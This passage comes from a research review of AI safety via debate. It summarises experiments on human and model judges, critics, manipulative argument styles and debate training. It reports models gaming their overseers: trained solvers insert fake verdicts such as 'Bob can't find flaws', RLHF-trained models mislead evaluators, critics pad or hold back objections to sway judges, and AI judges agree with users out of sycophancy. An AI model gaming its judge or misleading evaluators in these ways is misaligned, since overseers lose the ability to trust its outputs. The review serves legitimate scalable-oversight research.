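The order of the arguments caused much of the small models' loss of accuracy. With no instructions about what to believe, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect in the version where the researchers tested it.

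The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers instructed the models to answer as if they held either the right or the wrong general belief. With a wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. A model that kept its answer might have been unresponsive to good arguments, or it might have been following the instruction to keep its assigned perspective.

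The models then served on panels. When all three members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered members who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered members who were wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven copies, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. In the panels of three, outnumbered members who were right had been slightly more confident after the debate, on average, than those who were wrong.

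Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive when the two sides are otherwise equal, which would undercut the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The evidence for this is thin. In their main test on panels of three, which took confidence into account, the difference was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests they had run (p = 0.22). The models given false beliefs may also have held on to them more firmly. All the models were copies of a single model following instructions, so the finding is weak evidence about human juries.

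In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personal backgrounds, the pattern reversed, and the reversal was statistically significant. Among outnumbered members of seven-member panels, 27.8% of those who were wrong switched to the right answer, while 11.1% of those who were right abandoned it. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas panels of seven copies of one model got slightly worse. The experiment can't show whether the different models or the different backgrounds were responsible, but it gives some support to the theoretical case for diverse juries.

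### Winning by style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports a test of what happens inside a debate when one side argues manipulatively, whereas the experiments described so far compare debate with an alternative. Researchers at Brown University had language models argue over who the culprit was in four short detective stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom most readers of the story had blamed. Judges saw only the debate and earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict.

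The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four manipulative styles, while keeping to the facts of the story. The styles were repeatedly returning to the framing in the side's opening speech, padding its case with extra words and detail, using legal and forensic jargon, and relying on a logical fallacy. The manipulative side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of the 369 judges read one debate.

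The manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. When the first speaker was manipulative, 67% of judges sided with that speaker, compared with 50% when the second speaker was manipulative. The 8.6 points is half of that gap. However, the first speaker did best, at 71%, when neither side was manipulative. This may be chance, since that group had only 72 people, but it means the results show a clear benefit from manipulation only for second speakers.

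The four styles had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding. No single effect was statistically significant, since fewer than 80 people judged each style, so we can't tell from this experiment which tricks to worry about.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. They tested each one on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. So the 8.6 points don't measure the effect of a typical long-winded speech. They may be a fairer estimate of what training would produce, because training also keeps whatever moves the judge. But training can try far more than a few versions, and it would select for what works on the actual judge.

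The test was unfair to debate in one respect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the padding or the fallacy. Michael proposed this kind of rebuttal as the protection against manipulation, and the experiment doesn't test it.

Recognizing the manipulation may have helped judges resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased. People reported noticing bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the ordinary ones, which suggests that most of them couldn't detect the manipulation.

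Eight judges of manipulated debates said they had decided because of an inconsistency, and only two of them sided with the manipulative debater. Among the other judges who explained their verdicts, 63% sided with the manipulative debater. This is weak evidence that checking a story for contradictions protects judges, because eight people are very few and all of them had read the easiest of the four stories.

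People judged correctly only about 52% of the time overall, and no more often in the debates without manipulation, which is more troubling than the manipulation itself. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, unlike those in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The researchers attribute some of the errors to speaking order, because judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But that debater spoke first in the same two stories every time, and those stories may have been easier.

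This result also complicates the idea that debate works when the text is hidden, because these judges couldn't see the story either. In the reading-comprehension experiments, a debater could often find a sentence that more or less settled the question. In a detective story, both sides have the same facts and disagree about what they mean. In one of the stories, the deciding clue is the marks that a thief's heels left in a carpet, but an innocent colonel has a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. A debater could point out the heel marks, but couldn't make the judge see that they mattered more than the pockets.

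| Experiment | What the debaters could draw on | Judges right after debate | Winner wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A hidden story with the answer in it | up to 88% | 12% |
| Michael and colleagues | A hidden story with the answer in it | 84% | 16% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 70% | 30% |
| Carro and colleagues | General knowledge | 58% | 42% |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | A hidden story with clues in it | 52% | 48% |

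The questions differ too much for the table to be a fair ranking, and Rahman's judges were right 63% of the time before they read anything. But accuracy seems to depend less on whether the judge is ignorant than on whether a debater can show an ignorant judge something that settles the question.

### What a debater gains from truth and from style

Debate can both make judges more accurate and reward manipulation, because average accuracy depends on whether the true side has an advantage, while a debater's reward depends on everything that affects the verdict. Combining figures from the two 2026 experiments with human judges gives a rough idea of the size of each effect. Suppose the true side wins 57.6% of the time when both sides argue plainly, and a manipulative style raises either side's win rate by 8.6 points.

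| Chance of winning against a plain opponent | Plain style | Manipulative style |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the true answer | 58% | 66% |
| Defending the false answer | 42% | 51% |

Having the true answer raises a debater's chance of winning by about 15 percentage points, and being manipulative raises it by about 9. Training would reward both. If only the debater with the false answer is manipulative, it wins slightly more than half the time. If both debaters are manipulative, the advantages roughly cancel and judges are right 58% of the time again, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice both debaters learning to pad their speeches.

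The rules also affect how a debater can improve its chances of winning. A debater that chooses its own answer can win more often by choosing the true one. When the experimenter assigns the sides, as in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, a debater assigned the false answer can improve its chances only by changing how it argues.

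## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

Human judges are slow and expensive, so experiments with them rarely cover more than a few hundred debates. Using language models as judges lets researchers run thousands of debates and compare every verdict with a known answer. The debaters in these experiments are instructed to argue well but, unlike those of Kenton and colleagues, are not trained to persuade a particular judge.

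The largest early test was *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study with nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question, but it compared less well with a judge answering alone. When the researchers hid a source article from the judge, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article helped more. When they hid nothing, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did about the same, and the smallest judge did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

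In the same study, the evidence for debate was stronger when the models could choose which answer to defend. Judges were about as likely to accept a lone consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, so their acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1. With an opponent present, judges accepted wrong answers much less often (a large increase in s, as defined in the bridge example) and right answers slightly less often (a small increase in f).

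### Two confident debaters who are both wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B debated before smaller models from the same families. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples. Every debater chose its own position, and the judge could rule that both were right or both were wrong. Verdicts were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Judges usually did at least as well when they saw only the proposed answers, without any arguments.

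The worst results came from programming debates in which two copies of GPT-5-mini each defended a solution. The judge endorsed 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when a judge sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right.

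They later blamed faulty tests for much of this. One task asked for a series of dates including the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, the correct answer is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge endorsed them, and the test marked all three wrong. A later review flagged problems in 646 of the original benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

Faulty tests may well explain the programming results, but the puzzles have exact answers, and debate did poorly on most of the puzzles too. When one instance of GPT-5-mini proposed an answer and another criticised it, the judge was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% after consultancy. Debate did better only once, on the same puzzles, when the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the one that scored best.

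### When a critic helps the judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tried again with stronger models and cleaner tasks. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the earlier set. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it and explained why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

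Because most solutions were correct, a judge could have scored well on accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. If 60.8% of solutions were correct, a judge who approved all of them would have 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 38%.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Points gained over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
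|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The gains on the first three pairs are statistically significant, but the changes on the last two are not. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better after consultancy than it had with the original ones, and debate's advantage shrank to 7.3 points.

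For the larger Qwen pair, about 61% of wrong solutions survived consultancy and 33% survived debate, while the judge rejected roughly 5% of right solutions in both. Right solutions were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as wrong ones to survive consultancy and 2.9 times as likely to survive debate. Someone who was 50% confident in a solution beforehand should be 61% confident if it survived consultancy and 74% confident if it survived debate.

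Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps when two conditions hold. The first is that the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Every critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including in the two pairs that gained nothing from debate, so that advantage isn't enough. In those two pairs, the critic and the unaided judge were about equally good at spotting errors, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to the critic.

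The second condition is that the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarising it. In one programming problem, the proposer's code had to decide whether the subtree sizes of a tree with a given number of nodes could add up to a given total. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the code accepted 3. Without a critic, the Qwen judge retraced the examples supplied with the problem, added one trivial case and approved the code. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through a new example and found the bug.

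The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection very differently. The critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero, although here too it slightly misstated the program's incorrect output. The judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and then approved the program with 99% confidence.

These two examples fit the rates in the table, which cover only correct verdicts. On the pairs that gained nothing, the judge did its own checking much less often when a critic was present, as if the critic had made that unnecessary. But Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, including those from its own model family, and nobody compared a sample of its labels with a person's. A drop from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a labelling error, but the near-perfect scores are more doubtful.

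The experiment also included only five pairs, and the same two pairs failed both conditions, so it can't show whether either condition would matter without the other. The pairs that gained were the most capable ones, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate their two conditions from general ability.

One further test does support the first condition. When the 122B model that had written the debates replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge, the advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored about the same as the weaker one after debates, but it caught more errors without a critic. With the simpler instructions as well, the advantage was only 1.9 points, which could be chance. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help, so the original gain came from criticism, not just from having more to read.

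### Rebuttals that change nothing

Elasky and colleagues also removed every speech after the critic's opening. On the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, and its score didn't change significantly. The earlier DeepMind study likewise found no significant difference when it cut debates from three turns to one.

This fits poorly with the idea that truth emerges as two sides answer each other. It suggests that the judge gets nearly all its help from one good objection that shows it where to look. Neither experiment rules out that rebuttals would matter in longer arguments, where the proposer could hide a mistake several steps down. Rebuttals may also be more useful to models trained to use them.

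Rebuttals did affect the weakest pair, moving 104 of Qwen3-4B's verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way. Qwen3-4B then wrongly rejected fewer correct solutions but wrongly approved more incorrect ones, and the two effects cancelled out. It is likely to err by becoming more trusting just because somebody has replied, which is the mistake the engineer hopes for.

### Copying the critic

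A month later, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers concluded that their successful judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Recall fell by 25 and 34 percentage points in the other two pairs they examined.

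A judge who always copied the critic would score 100% when the critic was right and 0% when it was wrong, so these judges were not just copying. Some of the drop between the two cases must also come from the difficulty of the problems, because a judge would often fail anyway on problems that a strong critic gets wrong. But on every pair that gained from debate, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have got nearly the same verdicts from the critic alone.

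That would be fine if the developer already trusted the critic, but a judge is needed because nobody does. The critic in these experiments could agree with the proposer and had no reason to mislead anyone. One commenter on the post objected that this amounts to giving a grader extra help and isn't adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds. Their results so far show that a weak judge can use the judgement of an honest expert, but not that it would notice if the expert started lying.

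The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because it rewards judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. The researchers answered this well. If the judges had been guessing, the difference in how often they said "correct" would have given debate an advantage of only about one point on the larger Qwen pair, but the measured advantage was 14 points. The three gains in plain accuracy were still 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points.

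The updated post adds three pairs of models tested on competition mathematics, and debate beat consultancy for two of them. One was the gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing from debate on code, so whether debate helps depends on the task as well as the models. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy, 0.746 after debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. Debate looked useful here mainly because hearing only the proposer lowered the judge's score.

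### Checking a few facts can make things worse

Letting judges check some facts might keep them from relying too much on what debaters tell them. Another researcher tried this with 106 questions about invented countries. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a description of each country and debated each question three times, with one copy arguing for a wrong answer. The judge had not read the description but could ask a third copy, which had, a few yes-or-no questions.

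| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest side won, 70B judge | Dishonest side won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The larger judge was fooled about five times as often when it could ask two questions as when it could ask none. In a small extra test where it could ask 20 questions, it made no mistakes in 39 debates, but its original error rate would have produced fewer than one mistake on average.

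The researcher read the debates in which checking had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one and found two explanations. In one of them, which covered about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the fact-checker appeared to contradict a true statement. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid and didn't mention any dispute, so the fact-checker should have replied that the text didn't address the question. It replied "no" instead, and the honest debater lost credit for a claim that was essentially right.

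The smaller judge usually went wrong in another way. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, had it confirmed, and then trusted that debater on everything else. The engineer's corrected traffic total has the same effect on readers.

A better fact-checker would fix the first problem but not the second, because a judge with only two questions still has to know which claims the answer depends on, and a judge who knew that would need less help. The judge in this experiment was also right 98% of the time before any checking, so checking could raise its accuracy by at most two percentage points but could lower it by much more. The same two questions might have helped on harder debates.

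### Who speaks last

In some debates the two sides speak at the same time. In others they take turns, so the second speaker has read the first speaker's latest argument and gets the last word. The DeepMind study found no significant difference between these formats, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found a large one. Four models debated 145 mostly moral questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the models took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings.

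The studies may disagree because they used different kinds of questions. The DeepMind study used questions with right answers, which give a judge something besides the last speech to go on, while Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer. Carro and colleagues also used only one judge, and they have since found that the effect of speaking order varies greatly between models.

The 2025 experiment also tested whether models argue better for what they believe. The team counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently, even when the question was reworded. All four models won more often when defending such an answer than when opposing it. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

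But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which ones supported a model's own belief, it rated those against that belief as clearer and more relevant. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have already agreed with the debaters, which would explain both results. It picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If it shared most of the other models' moral views, models defending those views would often win even with worse arguments. The experiment would then be evidence about what judges already think rather than about how hard it is to lie.

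### Better advocates and badly placed replies

Some judges already use AI in their work, so courts have a practical interest in how easily a model can be persuaded. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases over 24,000 trials, reading one argument for each side in each trial.

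Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so a judge who looked only at the merits would have sided with each advocate about half the time. But the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this is what we want from a judge, because a better advocate may notice a legal point that the other one missed. Weaker advocates improved slightly when they could read the real lawyers' arguments, so content had some effect. But the judges also seem to have responded to things that lawyers don't value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so they are an unreliable standard. Suttle (2026)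 points out in *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society Gazette of Ireland, that nobody knows whether human judges are any harder to persuade.

Swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Random guessing would change it in 50%. The judge at 58%, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, had seemed the least open to persuasion, but it now looks as though it was mostly guessing. Only eight of the 20 judges consistently favoured the first or the second position. Order also affected the other 12 judges' verdicts, but without favouring either position overall, so a test for average bias would have missed the problem. A developer can detect it by running every debate in both orders and counting how often the verdicts disagree.

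Presenting an argument as a reply to the judge's own decision also changes its effect. Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide a case from the facts alone, then showed it an argument for the side it had rejected. In one version, the judge read the facts and the argument without seeing its earlier decision. In the other, it saw that decision, followed by the same argument as a message from the user.

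| Judge | Changed its decision, argument read afresh | Changed its decision, argument sent as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |

Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude results to sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with the user. The GPT-5.1 judge instead became less likely to change its decision after seeing it in writing. The argument was identical in both versions, so its quality explains neither reaction. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. But a debater who can respond to a judge's provisional verdict may gain a large advantage from the position of its reply alone. Showing the judge both sides in one document avoids this, because there is then no single user to agree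 with.

### Testing a critic before trusting its silence

The reader in the bridge example never knew how likely the critics were to find a bad weld. With an AI critic, a developer can measure this in advance by giving it work that contains known flaws and counting how many it reports. The developer also has to include sound work, because a critic that objects to everything would report every flaw.

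The programming problems and puzzles allow a version of this test, because hidden tests or answers show which solutions were wrong. The rates below are calculated from the counts Elasky and colleagues give for each critic. The last two columns show how much the critic's approval should change the confidence of someone who starts out 50% sure that a solution is correct.

| Critic | Wrong solutions caught | Right solutions rejected | Likelihood ratio of approval | Confidence after approval |
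|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 78% | 1% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 73% | 5% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 63% | 16% | 2.2 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 49% | 3% | 1.9 | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 47% | 4% | 1.8 | 64% |

The best of these critics approved more than a fifth of the wrong solutions, and the worst approved more than half. Each figure for the puzzles is based on only about 45 wrong solutions, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

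A critic's detection rate alone doesn't show whether it will help the judge. The Opus and gpt-oss critics caught almost the same share of errors, yet the Opus critic improved its judge's score by 15.7 points and the gpt-oss critic made no clear difference. The Opus judge had misjudged 37% of solutions when working alone, while the gpt-oss judge had misjudged only 17%. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the critic and judge together on a small sample of the real task. The audit should establish whether the critic beats the unaided judge and whether the judge checks what the critic tells it.

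Most safety arguments don't come with hidden tests, so a developer who wants to audit a critic of them has to plant flaws. The medical journals did this with their reviewers, and OpenAI did something similar with CriticGPT, a model it trained in 2024 to criticise code. People inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. Elasky and colleagues cite this work as evidence that model-written critiques help people find flaws, but note that critics also report problems that don't exist.

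Suppose a developer plants a bad weld in each of 50 bridge designs and the critic finds 40 of them. Its detection rate is 80%, but with a sample of 50 the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If the critic also objects to 2% of sound designs, its silence is roughly 3 to 9 times as likely for a sound design as for one with a bad weld. To show a much higher likelihood ratio, the developer would need a critic that misses almost no bad welds, and a larger sample of designs.

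Planted flaws may also be the wrong kind for testing critics. Someone who plants a bug usually starts from a sound program and changes a line, so the overall approach is still right. In 85% to 100% of the missed errors in the transcripts that Claude Opus reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's whole approach and checked the solution against it instead of against the problem. A critic could find every altered line and still make this mistake. A fairer test would include designs that rest on a wrong idea, such as a bridge designed correctly for lighter traffic than it will carry.

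Audit results can also go out of date. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work which found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. They also cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in skill, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A critic that caught 80% of the flaws in one model's designs may catch a much smaller share in its successor's, and the developer won't know until the critic is tested on flaws planted in the new designs.

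## What models learn when they are trained to win over a judge

An audit of a judge can go out of date faster than an audit of a critic, because training changes the arguments that the judge reads. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of ordinary wrong solutions, but 60% of those ending with a confident note that the author has double-checked everything. If one wrong solution in a hundred has such a note, an audit will find that the judge accepts 10.5% of wrong solutions. Training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so the note spreads. Once every solution has one, the judge accepts 60% of wrong solutions, although the judge hasn't changed. If it never rejects a right solution, the likelihood ratio of its approval has fallen from 9.5 to 1.7.

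### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked evaluators to check the models' answers from before and after training. In the reading task, evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

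The researchers designed the reward to resemble human approval. For the reading task, they tried one reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another that imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

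| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers they approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators of the trained model were less accurate than chance. In the programming task, evaluators' chance of catching a wrong program fell from about 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

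The trained models made up more convincing evidence. They also stopped making some obvious mistakes, such as switching from defending one answer to defending the other. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests, which the programs tended to pass. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. But it passed every test the evaluators thought of, while the untrained model's program failed the first one.

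These results may not reflect ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect, because they made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. Wen has defended the setup as realistic. Chandna and colleagues dispute that this experiment shows models learning to mislead people under normal conditions, but not that training on human approval gives models an incentive to do so. The figures in the table are therefore better evidence of how badly models trained on a faulty reward can mislead evaluators than of how often this happens in practice.

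### Declaring victory over an absent opponent

Kenton and colleagues measured the same kind of change with an AI judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it. The researchers had the correct answers, but in the main experiments they used them only for measurement.

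The comparison condition had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the steps of the solution.

During this training, the model began to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. In a separate run with a weakened judge, the model wrote remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

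In one solution from late in the main run, the model had to count the orders in which a secretary might type letters after lunch. A boss puts nine letters on a pile during the day, in numerical order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns that letter 8 is done and wonders how many orders are possible for the rest. The model assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which left 128 possible orders. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or it might arrive later in the afternoon.

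The solution then includes a review of itself from several points of view, with the line "Bob can't find flaws." Bob is the name the instructions gave to the critic. Nobody played the critic in this condition, so there was no critique, and the judge accepted the answer.

Such a boast works like the engineer's announcement, except that nobody had to think of it. The researchers had even instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language. Once nearly every solution contains a boast, the boasts can't help anyone tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge with experience of this model might learn to disregard them. But the researchers kept the judge fixed, so it couldn't learn from the solutions it had already seen.

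It is less clear how much the boasts themselves fooled the judge. The model also learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare that problems were flawed. Kenton and colleagues found that these habits were associated with high rewards for wrong answers, but they say they don't fully understand which ones mattered. Removing only the boasts and asking the judge again would show how much the boasts mattered.

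Another of their results helps explain why such habits spread so fast. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. A model rewarded by the judge had a much smaller drop in its ability to win the judge's approval on new problems. The judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, so a trick that exploits them can work again, whereas a trick for solving one problem may be useless on the next.

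### What the critic changed

Adding a critic prevented most of this. The link between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and the model's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers.

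The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. The plateau matters more because a developer who needs a judge usually has no correct answers to compare it with, and so can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the reward would keep rising past that point, giving the developer reason to continue training.

Slower training may explain part of the delay, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value when there was a critic, and only about half of the training examples taught the model to write solutions. A model that changes more slowly will also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses.

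The critic sometimes gave the judge specific help. In one problem, the solution found a lower bound for a sum and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no three positive numbers would produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution. In another problem, the solution was right, but the critic claimed that it contradicted itself. The judge rechecked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

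Early in training, the critic often admitted that it could find no error. By the end, the reward for winning had made such admissions rare, even in runs where the critic was described as an "Honest Broker" and instructed to confirm correct solutions.

The same happened when the researchers instructed the solver to give convincing wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily. One solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, the model stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues think this was the easier way to win. This mildly supports the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but an instruction to deceive is much easier to unlearn than a habit of deception that earlier training has rewarded.

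The researchers say they can tolerate a dishonest critic because users will see only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. But the arrangement requires both sides to keep trying to win. If the two copies of the model already shared a goal of deceiving the judge, they could cooperate, so the researchers want to start debate training before a model has that goal.

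### How the critic learned to cheat

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no limit on the length of its criticism, it wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because long answers swayed the judge. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues consider this the default result of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict the debaters.

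A judge can therefore lose the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, either because it has no critic and drifts towards approving everything, or because its critic is unrestricted and it drifts towards rejecting everything.

The researchers fixed the problem by capping criticisms at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing the critic for going over, while letting it think privately for as long as it needed. All three limits worked about equally well, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge, so the cap must sometimes exclude good criticism as well as padding. Even with the cap, Kenton and colleagues found critics writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

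Another team's training runs, also from 2026, had no such remedy. The team trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to school competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke last. It learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then condemn it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

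Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. With the weak judge, it ended up between the accuracy of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained on correct answers. A judge can reject most correct solutions and still reward the right behaviour, as long as it rejects wrong ones more often. If it rejects 90% of correct solutions and 97% of wrong ones, a correct solution is more than three times as likely to survive. The training method compared several attempts at the same problem, so an attempt only had to do better than the others, and correct ones would have done so on average.

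These results come from a single training run per condition, and the team says it worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were also too easy. Qwen could already solve most of them, so the other team probably had to limit the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. But both teams agree that critics learn to exploit the judge. They disagree mainly about how much damage this does, and the word limit may explain some of that disagreement.

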